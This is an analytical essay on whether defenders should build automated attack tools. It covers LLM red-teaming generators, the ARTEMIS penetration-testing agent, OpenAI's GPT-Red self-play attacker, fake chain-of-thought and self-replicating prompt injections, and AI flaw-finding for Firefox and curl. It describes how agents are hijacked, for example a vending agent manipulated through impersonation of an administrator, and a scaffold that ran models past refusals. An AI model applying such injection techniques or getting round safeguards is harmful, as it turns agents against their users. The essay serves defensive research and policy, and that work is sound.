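# Automated attack tools and the dual-use problem: must defenders build what adversaries could copy?

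## What are automated attack tools, and why is building them disputed?

People who protect computer systems have long attacked those systems themselves. A company hires specialists to try to break into its network, agrees with them on what they may touch, and repairs the weaknesses they find. Attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses is called red teaming, and also penetration testing when the target is a network or a piece of software. During the 2020s, researchers and companies have handed a growing share of this work to automated attack tools, which are software or AI models that find or carry out attacks with little human work on each one. These tools work just as well without the owner's consent, so they are dual-use, meaning they can serve protection and harm equally well. This is why people who agree about the danger of attacks still disagree about whether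 defenders should build the tools.

In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software, an exploit is a working way to abuse the flaw, and a patch is a change meant to remove it. Stopping one exploit does not always remove the flaw. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, set AI systems to attack and repair the same programs. In 92 of 524 test intervals (stretches in which the code did not change), a different exploit succeeded after the original one had stopped working. Some of those intervals fell in the middle of a repair, so the figure is not a failure rate for completed patches.

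### Attackers aimed at AI models

Testers look for a chatbot's faults by asking it questions that might make it say or do something it shouldn't. At first people wrote these questions by hand, which was slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a second language model to write them. The target chatbot answered the questions, and a classifier (a program trained to sort text) picked out the offensive answers. The method found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

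Later tools also refine what they write. In *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models* (2023), people supply a small stock of hostile prompts, a model writes new ones in the same manner, and another model scores how harmful the target's replies are. The prompts that score well join the stock and the cycle starts again. *AutoRed* (2025), which presents a more recent generator of this kind, gives the general aim as a formula:

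$$\max_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y)]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *p* is the target model, *y* is a possible reply, and *R* is a score that rises with the harm in the reply. The tool searches for the prompt with the highest expected score. *R* needs to be accurate, because otherwise the search will collect prompts that get high scores for harmless replies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed 23 red-teaming resources and found that over half of the tools able to run tests used an AI model as the scorer. The reviewer found no discussion of how reliable those scores were.

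The same review compares AI red teaming with a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank gives them only lockpicks, it learns about the locks but not whether someone could persuade a clerk to open the door. For AI systems that read email or web pages, the equivalent of persuading the clerk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the system reads to make it act against its user. An office assistant with access to company mail might read such a message and send private files to the attacker. A tool that only tries rude questions in a chat window will never find this vulnerability.

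### Agents aimed at software and networks

An offensive agent is an AI model connected to software tools that selects and carries out steps of a computer intrusion. The software around the model, which supplies the tools and executes the model's choices, is called the harness or scaffold. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe an agent they built, ARTEMIS, in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. It is a good example because they tested it on a large university's live network of about 8,000 machines and paid ten professionals to attack the same network.

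In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and assigns jobs to sub-agents, each with instructions written for its job. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once in the trial. A triage component checks findings before submission. Lin and colleagues scored every valid finding for technical difficulty and severity. The better of two ARTEMIS configurations submitted eleven findings, nine of them valid, and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

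*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) pairs this result with a price of $18 an hour, against $60 for a human tester, as though the same configuration had achieved both. The configuration that came second cost $59 an hour, hardly cheaper than a person. The $18 version ran on a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5. Only 55% of its findings were valid and it ranked seventh, though beating five of the ten professionals at that price is still striking.

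The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, which favoured the attackers. ARTEMIS did badly with graphical interfaces, and without hints it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through one. Lin and colleagues therefore give good evidence that an agent can compete with professionals at finding security flaws, but very little evidence about whether it can get past a defender who is trying to stop it.

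### What is new about agents

Security workers have shared automated tools for decades. Nessus scans machines for known weaknesses, and Metasploit packages ready-made exploits for an operator to launch. Fuzzers feed a program masses of malformed input until it fails. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue that AI agents differ from these tools because their behaviour, impact and users are all indeterminate.

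Agents behave less predictably than older tools such as Nessus, which gives much the same report when run twice on the same machine. An agent chooses its next step using a probabilistic model, so nobody can list its actions in advance, and the reasons the model gives afterwards may be invented. The operator can also swap in a stronger model after the maker releases the tool. Happe and colleagues mention a penetration-testing agent called cochise, whose success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with a newer generation of models. A maker's judgement that an agent is too weak to be dangerous therefore applies only to the models available at the time.

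The problem with impact is clearest in disclosure. The author of a conventional exploit knows which product it breaks and can practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling whoever can fix the flaw before publishing. An agent is built to look for any flaws a target has, so there is no single party to warn. A web page that the agent scans could also contain a prompt injection that redirects it to attack someone else's site.

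Offensive security work used to require long training, which also taught some professional ethics. People without that training can now ask an agent to write an exploit.

Happe and colleagues concede that each kind of indeterminacy has precedents in earlier tools. Nobody knows in advance what a fuzzer will find, but its findings have no effect until someone acts on them. A Nessus scan can disrupt delicate equipment in a power plant, but few people have the access to run one there. Metasploit made exploits available to many more people, but its modules were a fixed set and the operator chose the target. In each case, some other limit remained in place. They claim that agents loosen all these limits at once, and that restrictions in one area can no longer make up for openness in another.

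This argument is conceptual, and they offer no measurements to support it. In the ARTEMIS trial, no agent strayed outside the permitted network, which seems to count against part of the argument, but a member of the research team watched every session and could end it at any moment. An intruder running the same agent would also supervise it, but would let the attack proceed. Human oversight guards against accidents by well-meaning operators, as Happe and colleagues point out, but it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse.

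Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers on AI agents and security, and classed 60 of the 113 systems built for security work (53.1%) as directly offensive or broadly dual-use. The count covers published systems and does not measure how often anyone misuses them, but it does show that attackers' tools and defenders' tools are hard to treat as separate groups. They differ more in how much autonomy their makers allow them. Of the 47 purely offensive systems, 39 run from start to finish without human approval, compared with 5 of the 35 purely defensive ones. Shahriar and colleagues attribute this partly to a difference in acceptable risk, because a defensive agent that wrongly cuts a machine off the network harms the organization it is meant to protect.

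### The argument for building and the argument against

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue at length for building automated attack tools, roughly as follows.

1. Scarce human skill has so far limited attackers to a few valuable targets or to crude mass attacks. Agents lift that limit, because when an attempt costs almost nothing, a low success rate across thousands of targets still pays.
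2. Safeguards in commercial models will not prevent this. Attackers can use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run, and can train the safeguards away.
3. Defenders cannot predict or match attacks on that scale by human effort, or with tools that only look for flaws and never try to exploit them.
4. Therefore defenders must build offensive agents of their own, or fall behind attackers who will have them anyway.

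The prediction that attackers will automate looks better supported now than when Zhuo and colleagues made it. To the objection that criminals would shun unreliable tools, they replied that phishing kits were unreliable at first too. According to Happe and colleagues, by July 2026 a language model had carried out a documented ransomware operation, JadePuffer, in full. One company's restraint cannot keep the capability rare, either. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level intrusion tasks, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Both developers are well-funded laboratories, so the scores are weak evidence of how soon a criminal gang will have the same capability.

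The step I would press hardest, were one to argue with Zhuo and colleagues, is

 the claim that only an agent that attacks can prepare a defender for agents that attack. Faster patching or tighter access might do some of the same work, and the inevitability of attacks does not settle how much. It is also not the reason that most builders give. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers that present offensive agents. In 39 of them the stated benefit was relief for the shortage of human testers or wider access to security testing; only 8 spoke of preparing defenders.

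The argument against starts from the tool itself.

1. Anyone who obtains an offensive agent can point it at a target that never consented, and the agent improves with each new model at no cost to its holder.
2. An attacker can use a new capability at once, while defenders have to check reports, write patches and get people to install them.
3. Finding out that an attack is feasible, and how to assemble a tool for it, takes time and skill. Whoever demonstrates the attack or publishes the tool saves attackers part of that effort.
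4. Therefore building and showing the capability shortens the attackers' road, and in the short term it may help them more than it helps defenders.

How much the saved effort matters depends on the attacker. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, scaffolds become a commodity once published, but state-backed groups and organised criminals already had the expertise to write their own. On that view, publication mainly helps moderately skilled attackers. It is also uncertain whether attackers gain more than defenders. Heldt and colleagues tested AI systems in five non-public software environments, and the systems scored higher at repair in two and higher at attack in three, though the scoring rules for the two roles differed.

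### Building, demonstrating and releasing

Much of the dispute comes from treating three decisions as one: building the tool, demonstrating that it works, and releasing it to others. The argument against building rests mostly on what outsiders learn or receive, but they get neither knowledge nor the tool itself if it stays in a sealed laboratory, unless it leaks or escapes.

Zhuo and colleagues call in their title for teaching agents to hack, but they do not want those agents widely distributed. One can therefore accept their whole case for building offensive agents and still refuse to publish one. They would confine the agents to audited cyber ranges, which are isolated replicas of real systems with a tamper-evident log of every action. Each version would be tested for attacking skill, and the results would determine where it may run. Developers would then turn the record of successful attacks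 into patches and regression tests (checks that an old flaw has not come back), and use it to train agents that can only detect and repair. Zhuo and colleagues would release these defensive agents to the public.

Some papers take positions in between. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of coding agents as penetration testers, comes with its test code, results and a few redacted records of what the agents did, but its authors withheld the full logs to avoid circulating a collection of exploits. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) argues that any release of such agents creates a risk of misuse and calls for strict access control.

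Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS, demonstrated it and released the code. They argue that many organisations cannot afford human testing or get access to the commercial agents, that regulators need evidence, and that other researchers must be able to reproduce results. They add that the extra risk is minimal, given what others have already released and how easily such tools can be made. This last reason appeals to counterfactual possession, the case in which an attacker would have had the knowledge without the publication. Their own results weaken it somewhat, because GPT-5 scored 53.2 points inside ARTEMIS, 38.6 inside OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 inside CyAgent, an older research scaffold. Two other agents refused the task outright, but ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models without a refusal. The scaffold was evidently useful to anyone who lacked one, and how much its release helped such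 a person depends on how soon they would have written an equivalent.

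## Do developers need automated attackers to make their AI models robust?

Zhuo and colleagues argue for attack tools because they expect criminals to automate their attacks. Developers of AI models have another reason to want these tools, which would hold even if criminals never automated anything. Developers can make a model more robust, meaning that it keeps doing what its user asked when someone tries to divert it, by training it on attacks until it learns to resist them. This method, called adversarial training, requires a great many attacks.

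The argument for automated attackers is that a model must see many varied attacks to learn general resistance, because from a small set it learns to spot only those particular attacks. People write attacks slowly. Developers can reuse old ones, but each new model resists more of them, until the collection is no longer useful for training and every model gets a perfect score on it. Real attackers adapt their methods to the current model, so a developer who tests only with old attacks will overestimate how robust the model is. The developer therefore needs a steady supply of new attacks fitted to the current model, and only an automated attacker can produce them at the scale of training. The evidence for the earlier steps is good, but the claim that only automation can supply enough attacks needs more care.

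### Stored attacks and attackers who adapt

Developers can get large numbers of attacks from human testers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released a collection of 38,961 attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a three-week competition in which 464 people tried prompt injections on AI agents. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The prize pool was $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack.

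However, such a collection becomes outdated quickly. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, replayed the competition's stored attacks, from late 2025, against OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. The model resisted all of them, but when an automated attacker wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, just under 4% of its attempts succeeded. A developer who tested only with the stored attacks would have concluded that the weakness was gone.

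Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get a model past its own safety rules). Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues then used adaptive attackers, who study a defence and adjust their attacks to it, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. Some of the failed defences had used adversarial training, so training on attacks does not guarantee robustness to new ones.

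This is strong evidence that developers need adaptive testing, but weaker evidence that they need to automate it. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they tried. The researchers call human testers the most effective source of attacks fitted to a particular defence, and recommend automated ones because people are expensive and vary in skill. They deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how many resources breaking it would take. Their results therefore support automation as a way to save money and time. OpenAI has since made the separate claim that machines also find attacks that people miss.

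### From prompt-writing models to trained attackers

In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained some of their attackers by reinforcement learning, in which a model gradually produces more of the outputs that earn a reward. Their classifier supplied the reward.

Many other methods followed, but nobody could say which worked best, because researchers measured success in different ways. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine incompatible set-ups. Merely changing how much of a reply the test examined could shift the measured success of an attack by up to 30%. They proposed a common test with 510 harmful behaviours and a fixed way to compute the attack success rate:

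$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *g* is the attack method, which writes *N* prompts *x* to draw out a behaviour *y* from the target model *f*. The target's reply to each prompt is cut off at *T* tokens (pieces of words), and a classifier *c* outputs 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so an attacker who succeeds once in a hundred tries has a rate of 1%, even if the attacker needed only one success.

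Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every method failed against at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one method. They also trained a small open model against a continually updated pool of attacks. The kind of attack used in training then succeeded 5.9% of the time against that model, compared with 31.8% against a similar-sized chatbot from Meta. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike those in the pool, so a tool that produces only one kind of attack is of limited use for training. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that general robustness may require training against several kinds.

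Automated attackers often either repeated a known strategy or came up with new ones that failed, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). OpenAI's researchers developed a method that gives the attacker a higher reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones and writes a separate scoring rule for each goal. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which describes the method, claims to be the first to automate red teaming for prompt injections hidden in outside material. Earlier tools had struggled with these injections because no single classifier could recognise everything an attacker might want.

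OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a model trained to attack the company's browser agent. The attacker can test each attack in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning before settling on a final version. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports, and that it retrained the agent on them and released the new version to users. OpenAI also concedes that prompt injection, like fraud against people, will probably never be fully solved.

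### How GPT-Red works

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a larger attacker of the same kind. It learns by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time, so each faces a harder test as the other improves. Wallace and colleagues describe the training as a repeated round:

1. The training program selects a task, such as answering email, and one of several defender models to carry it out.
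2. It chooses where the attacker may write, for instance in the body of one message, and gives the attacker a goal, such as obtaining private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happened and revises it. These trials do not count towards the result.
4. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks look for breaches of the rules, and an attack that breaks them earns nothing.
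5. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task and carries on from there.
6. The program scores both models and adjusts them.

The attacker earns a reward if it follows the rules and achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could score perfectly by refusing to open any email. In the agent tasks, both models can go unrewarded, for example when an attack confuses the defender so much that it completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's goal.

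Each scenario also has a threat model, which states what the attacker can see and change. GPT-Red may alter one tool response (such as a search result) or a few ordinary files, but it cannot change the user's standing instructions or how the tools work. It usually sees the user's latest request and the original text it will alter, and it gets a limited number of trials. Sometimes it also sees a full record of what the defender did in those trials. These limits rule out attacks that no outsider could carry out, since the defender would learn nothing useful from them. The threat model is still generous to the attacker, because a stranger who sends a malicious email does not normally know what the recipient has just asked an assistant to do.

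In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to probe each model separately. Over a long run, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a trick, then rose again when the attacker found another.

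GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent products, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run on record. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on, so GPT-5.6 was not among the models GPT-Red trained against.

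### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) compares the automated attacker of that name with human testers in a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent that Andon Labs built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the live agent by impersonating a trusted administrator, and achieved all three goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way at the time of the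 announcement.

An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that OpenAI calls fake chain of thought. The attacker's text imitates the notes a model writes as it works through a problem, and the model treats the attacker's claim as a conclusion it has already reached. OpenAI says these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model in the chat.

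OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals. This matters because a model can easily become harder to attack by becoming less useful.

### Checking the figures

The comparison between 84% and 13% is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's announcement describes both numbers as shares of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues report average attack success rates for the same experiment, which the HarmBench formula shows are a different quantity. If the human figure is an average over individual attacks, the comparison sets a typical human attempt against the result of a long machine search. Some of their other results fit this reading. GPT-5.5, with no special training and no chance to practise on the target, did about as well as the humans. It did much better once it could practise, and GPT-Red did better still. A good part of the gap between GPT-Red and people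 therefore seems to come from practice on the target, which any capable model could use.

The human testers also varied in skill. Dziemian and colleagues let anyone enter, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Participants spread their effort over 13 models whose names were hidden, and they usually had to hide the attack from the user as well as make it work. An internal copy of the competition can reproduce the scenarios, but it cannot reproduce a specialist who has a week to spend on one target. Wallace and colleagues themselves say the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of kinds of attack that it never tries.

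The vending-machine trial is more convincing as evidence that attacks rehearsed in simulation also work on a live system. But it involved only one system, and the simulation closely matched it. An outsider would first have to build a similar simulation.

People also found the fake chain of thought attack without GPT-Red's help. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), an unconnected team devised a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a contest that OpenAI had launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version before the team first described theirs in public. A skilled human team could find this class of attack, so GPT-Red's ability to write enough variants to train a model was probably more valuable than its discovery of the attack.

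The 0.05% figure is the most impressive of OpenAI's results but the least informative, because GPT-Red wrote both the attacks GPT-5.6 trained on and the attacks used in the test. Other measurements of GPT-5.6 are much less reassuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a success rate of about 3.8% in the copied competition, and the remaining results vary widely.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result | Reported by |
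|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeed | OpenAI |
| Stored human attacks from the competition | none succeed | Wallace and colleagues |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the copied competition | about 3.8% succeed | The Decoder |
| Fake chain of thought | under 10% succeed | OpenAI |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23% succeed | MIT Technology Review |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a field of work kept out of training | the model resists between just over 50% and 89% | Wallace and colleagues |

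The last row is the best guide to how the model handles unfamiliar tasks, because it includes agentic coding, which OpenAI left out of the adversarial training. Some of the failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score. They ran the copied competition without the filters and monitoring that normally surround a product, so a real attacker would probably do worse than the table's result for that competition suggests.

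Small percentages still matter when attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts are independent and each has a 3.8% chance of success, an attacker has a 54% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and a 98% chance within 100. At 0.05% per attempt, the chance within 100 attempts is about 5%. Real attempts are not independent, because variants of one idea tend to fail together and a watchful operator may block the sender. The calculation still shows why a developer can report a large improvement and have a model that a patient attacker will eventually divert.

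All the figures in the table come from OpenAI's own tests. The competition, which the company Gray Swan AI ran with support from the UK AI Security Institute, provides an outside measurement for earlier models. Dziemian and colleagues found all 13 models vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results confirm that the models tested from OpenAI's GPT-5 family had the weakness. They cannot verify the improvement that OpenAI claims for GPT-5.6, because the competition took place before that model existed. The competition is only partly independent, because employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

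### What an automated attacker can miss

GPT-Red looks for ways to achieve the goals it receives. MIT Technology Review reports that it is still weak at attacks that unfold over a long conversation and attacks through images. It has had less training on both, and on jailbreaks. OpenAI still uses human testers, and sometimes asks GPT-Red for all the variations of an attack that a person invented. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told the magazine that the results looked promising and that it would help to know where human testing is most needed.

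A later discovery shows how much an automated attacker's findings depend on the goals it is given. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that make an agent copy them into its own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), from the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, OpenAI found these attacks in June, after adding copying to the attacker's goals. The company saw no sign of them outside its training environments and now trains future models against them.

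The idea of copying already existed, since Dziemian and colleagues cite 2024 work on injections that spread between agents. The most elaborate example, which led its target through a chain of messages, also didn't require a specially trained attacker. CBINEWS reports that GPT-5.5 found it while running in OpenAI's coding harness. The automated search added proof that particular models were vulnerable to the attack, as well as examples to train on.

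### How far the argument goes

The best evidence for training a special attacker comes from a smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues. They trained a GPT-5-series model to resist three different attackers: an ordinary model told to attack, an ordinary model that could also practise on the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker gave the fastest improvement and the best final result on direct prompt injections that the defender had not seen. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, because those models differ in much besides their exposure to GPT-Red.

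The experiment compares automated attackers only with one another, so it does not show what OpenAI would have achieved by spending the same money on human testers, or on limiting what an agent can do once someone has hijacked it. Still, a developer who wants to build resistance into the model itself has good reason to automate, because human-written attacks become outdated from one model to the next and training needs new ones throughout.

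The argument is much weaker for organisations that build products on someone else's model. They usually cannot retrain that model, so they have no use for millions of training attacks. They need adaptive tests of their own products, but GPT-5.5's results suggest that a capable general model, given practice, could do much of that work alongside human testers. The robustness case for building something like GPT-Red therefore applies mainly to the few companies that train the most widely used models.

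It also gives those companies little reason to release what they build. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from its products so that adversaries don't get the malicious skills it trained into the attacker. OpenAI's customers still benefit because the model they use was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but users of other companies' models do not.

OpenAI published the training method and a number of example attacks but declined to release the tool itself, GPT-Red. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of its creators, told MIT Technology Review that nobody could easily train a similar attacker from the idea alone. The project took more than a year and had the backing of one of the world's richest companies. This difficulty protects the trained model better than it protects the general capability, since GPT-5.5 already improved greatly on the human results once it could practise on its target. OpenAI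 is withholding GPT-Red's advantage over GPT-5.5, which was clearest in ten data-theft tests against a coding agent, where GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tests but stalled on the hard ones.

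## Does automated flaw-finding help those who must repair software?

OpenAI could respond to thousands of GPT-Red's attacks at once by training its next model on them. But makers of ordinary software mostly repair flaws one at a time, and each repair protects only the people who install it. Finding a thousand flaws in a program overnight doesn't by itself make the program's users safer, and they may be in more danger because an attacker can run a similar tool.

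### From a flaw to a protected user

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program and software library for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and a great many servers. In *The pressure* (2026) he describes what each report of a security flaw requires of his team. With the later stages added, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Someone checks that the flaw is real and that nobody has reported it before.
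2. The team judges how much harm it could do.
3. A developer writes a patch, and others check that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else.
4. The team works out which versions contain the flaw and writes an advisory, a public notice explaining it.
5. The project releases a new version.
6. Users install the new version, or wait for the manufacturer of their phone or television to supply it.

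An attacker needs only one exploit that works against someone who has not installed the fix. Attackers can discard false leads, ignore other flaws and leave the program unrepaired. Stenberg warns in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that attackers can use the same tools to find the same flaws before projects have the time and people to fix them. He expects installing the fixes to take even longer, but gives no measurements.

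A patch can also help attackers for a while, because it shows where the flaw was, and an open-source project like curl cannot hide the changed code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update.

However, a working exploit may need more than one flaw. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage from a break-in, so an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the page-handling code with another that escapes the sandbox. Fixing either flaw disables the exploit, so a repair is more valuable in Firefox than in a program where any single serious flaw gives an intruder full control.

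### Firefox's record month

The best evidence that defenders can turn automated flaw-finding into repairs comes from Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in April 2026. That is almost twenty times the 2025 monthly average of 21.5 given in Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

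Of the 423 flaws, Mozilla credits Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271, all fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's own staff found the remaining 111, about a third with the same model, a third with other AI models and a third by older methods such as fuzzing. AI found roughly 345 in total, and possibly more, since some of the outsiders probably used AI too.

Mozilla's earlier attempts, which asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and point out flaws, failed because they produced too many false alarms. The newer system lets the model write and run tests, so it can discard any suspected flaw it cannot reproduce. Mozilla ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file. The rest of the pipeline removed duplicates, tracked the findings and passed them to engineers. Mozilla calls discovery "necessary but not sufficient", and says that each project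 has to build the surrounding pipeline to suit its own code and working habits. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It bases this rating on how the program crashes and does not require a working exploit. Mozilla assumes that a determined attacker could exploit such a crash and generally does not test that assumption, which leaves its engineers more time for repairs.

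Zhuo and colleagues claim that defenders need agents that exploit flaws as well as look for them. Mozilla's system does more than look, since it triggers each flaw to prove it is real, but it usually stops well short of a complete attack. Mozilla could still repair hundreds of flaws, because a developer who can change the source code often needs only proof that a flaw exists.

The Firefox figures count repairs that reached users, which makes them much better evidence than a count of discoveries. They do not show how many attacks the repairs prevented. Two of the flaws that Mozilla describes had been in the browser for 15 and 20 years, and nobody can say whether or when attackers would have found them. Mozilla also started with unusual advantages: security engineers, a system for automated testing and early access to a leading model.

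### DARPA's contest

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested whether software could also do the repairs. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran for two years and ended in August 2025 with a final between seven teams. Their systems had to find and patch flaws without human help in 54 million lines of code based on real open-source programs. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in this code.

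In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The figures in the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. Some accounts give lower percentages for the final because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws. The teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes.

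DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* also gives an average cost of about $152 per successful task. Tasks included proving that a flaw existed, patching it, assessing a bug report and submitting a bundle of these, so the average is not the price of a repair. The finalists spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That is too high for a single repair, because seven teams did much of the same work and also found flaws that nobody had planted. The true cost of a patch lies somewhere between the two figures.

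The systems found 18 unplanted flaws, 12 in Java programs and 6 in C programs. They produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws, although they had done about equally well on planted flaws in both languages. Success with planted flaws evidently did not guarantee success with real ones. Six flaws are too few to establish a pattern, but curl and much other widely used software are written in C.

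DARPA's results also do not include how long maintainers took to check and accept the patches for real flaws, or how long users took to install them.

### curl and the flood of good reports

The people who maintain open-source programs, often for little or no pay, do not control how fast others look for flaws in their code. During 2025 and early 2026, people sent the curl project so many worthless AI-written reports that on 1 February 2026 it closed its bug bounty, which paid for reports of security flaws. When curl returned in March to HackerOne, the service it had previously used to receive reports, the worthless ones had practically stopped.

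Good reports replaced them in much larger numbers. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg says 15–16% of reports turn out to describe real vulnerabilities, slightly more than before AI-written reports became common. More of the others identify ordinary bugs than before. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* mentions 18 reports that arrived within 24 hours, as many as the project would have received in two months two years earlier.

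At one report a day, a 15% confirmation rate means about one confirmed vulnerability a week, and each has to go through every stage from checking to release. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for the project. Stenberg, who usually works 50 hours a week on curl, was working more than ever and worried about his colleagues' health. Better reports had made his work harder in one respect, because a maintainer can reject a worthless report but has to fix a real flaw.

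Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Python, git, Wireshark and more than twenty other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. The poll was informal, and maintainers who were getting many reports were more likely to answer, but the projects include some of the most widely used software in the world.

Most of the flaws in curl were minor. When Stenberg wrote *The pressure* in May, the most recent one that the project had rated high severity dated from October 2023. The pattern continued in November, when OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking open-source software, sent curl a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

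| Verdict on the claimed vulnerability | Number |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability, in each case of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The patch that came with the last of these would have created the flaw it was meant to remove. Some of the other suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. When Stenberg published the verdicts, the team still had eleven of the bugs to fix.

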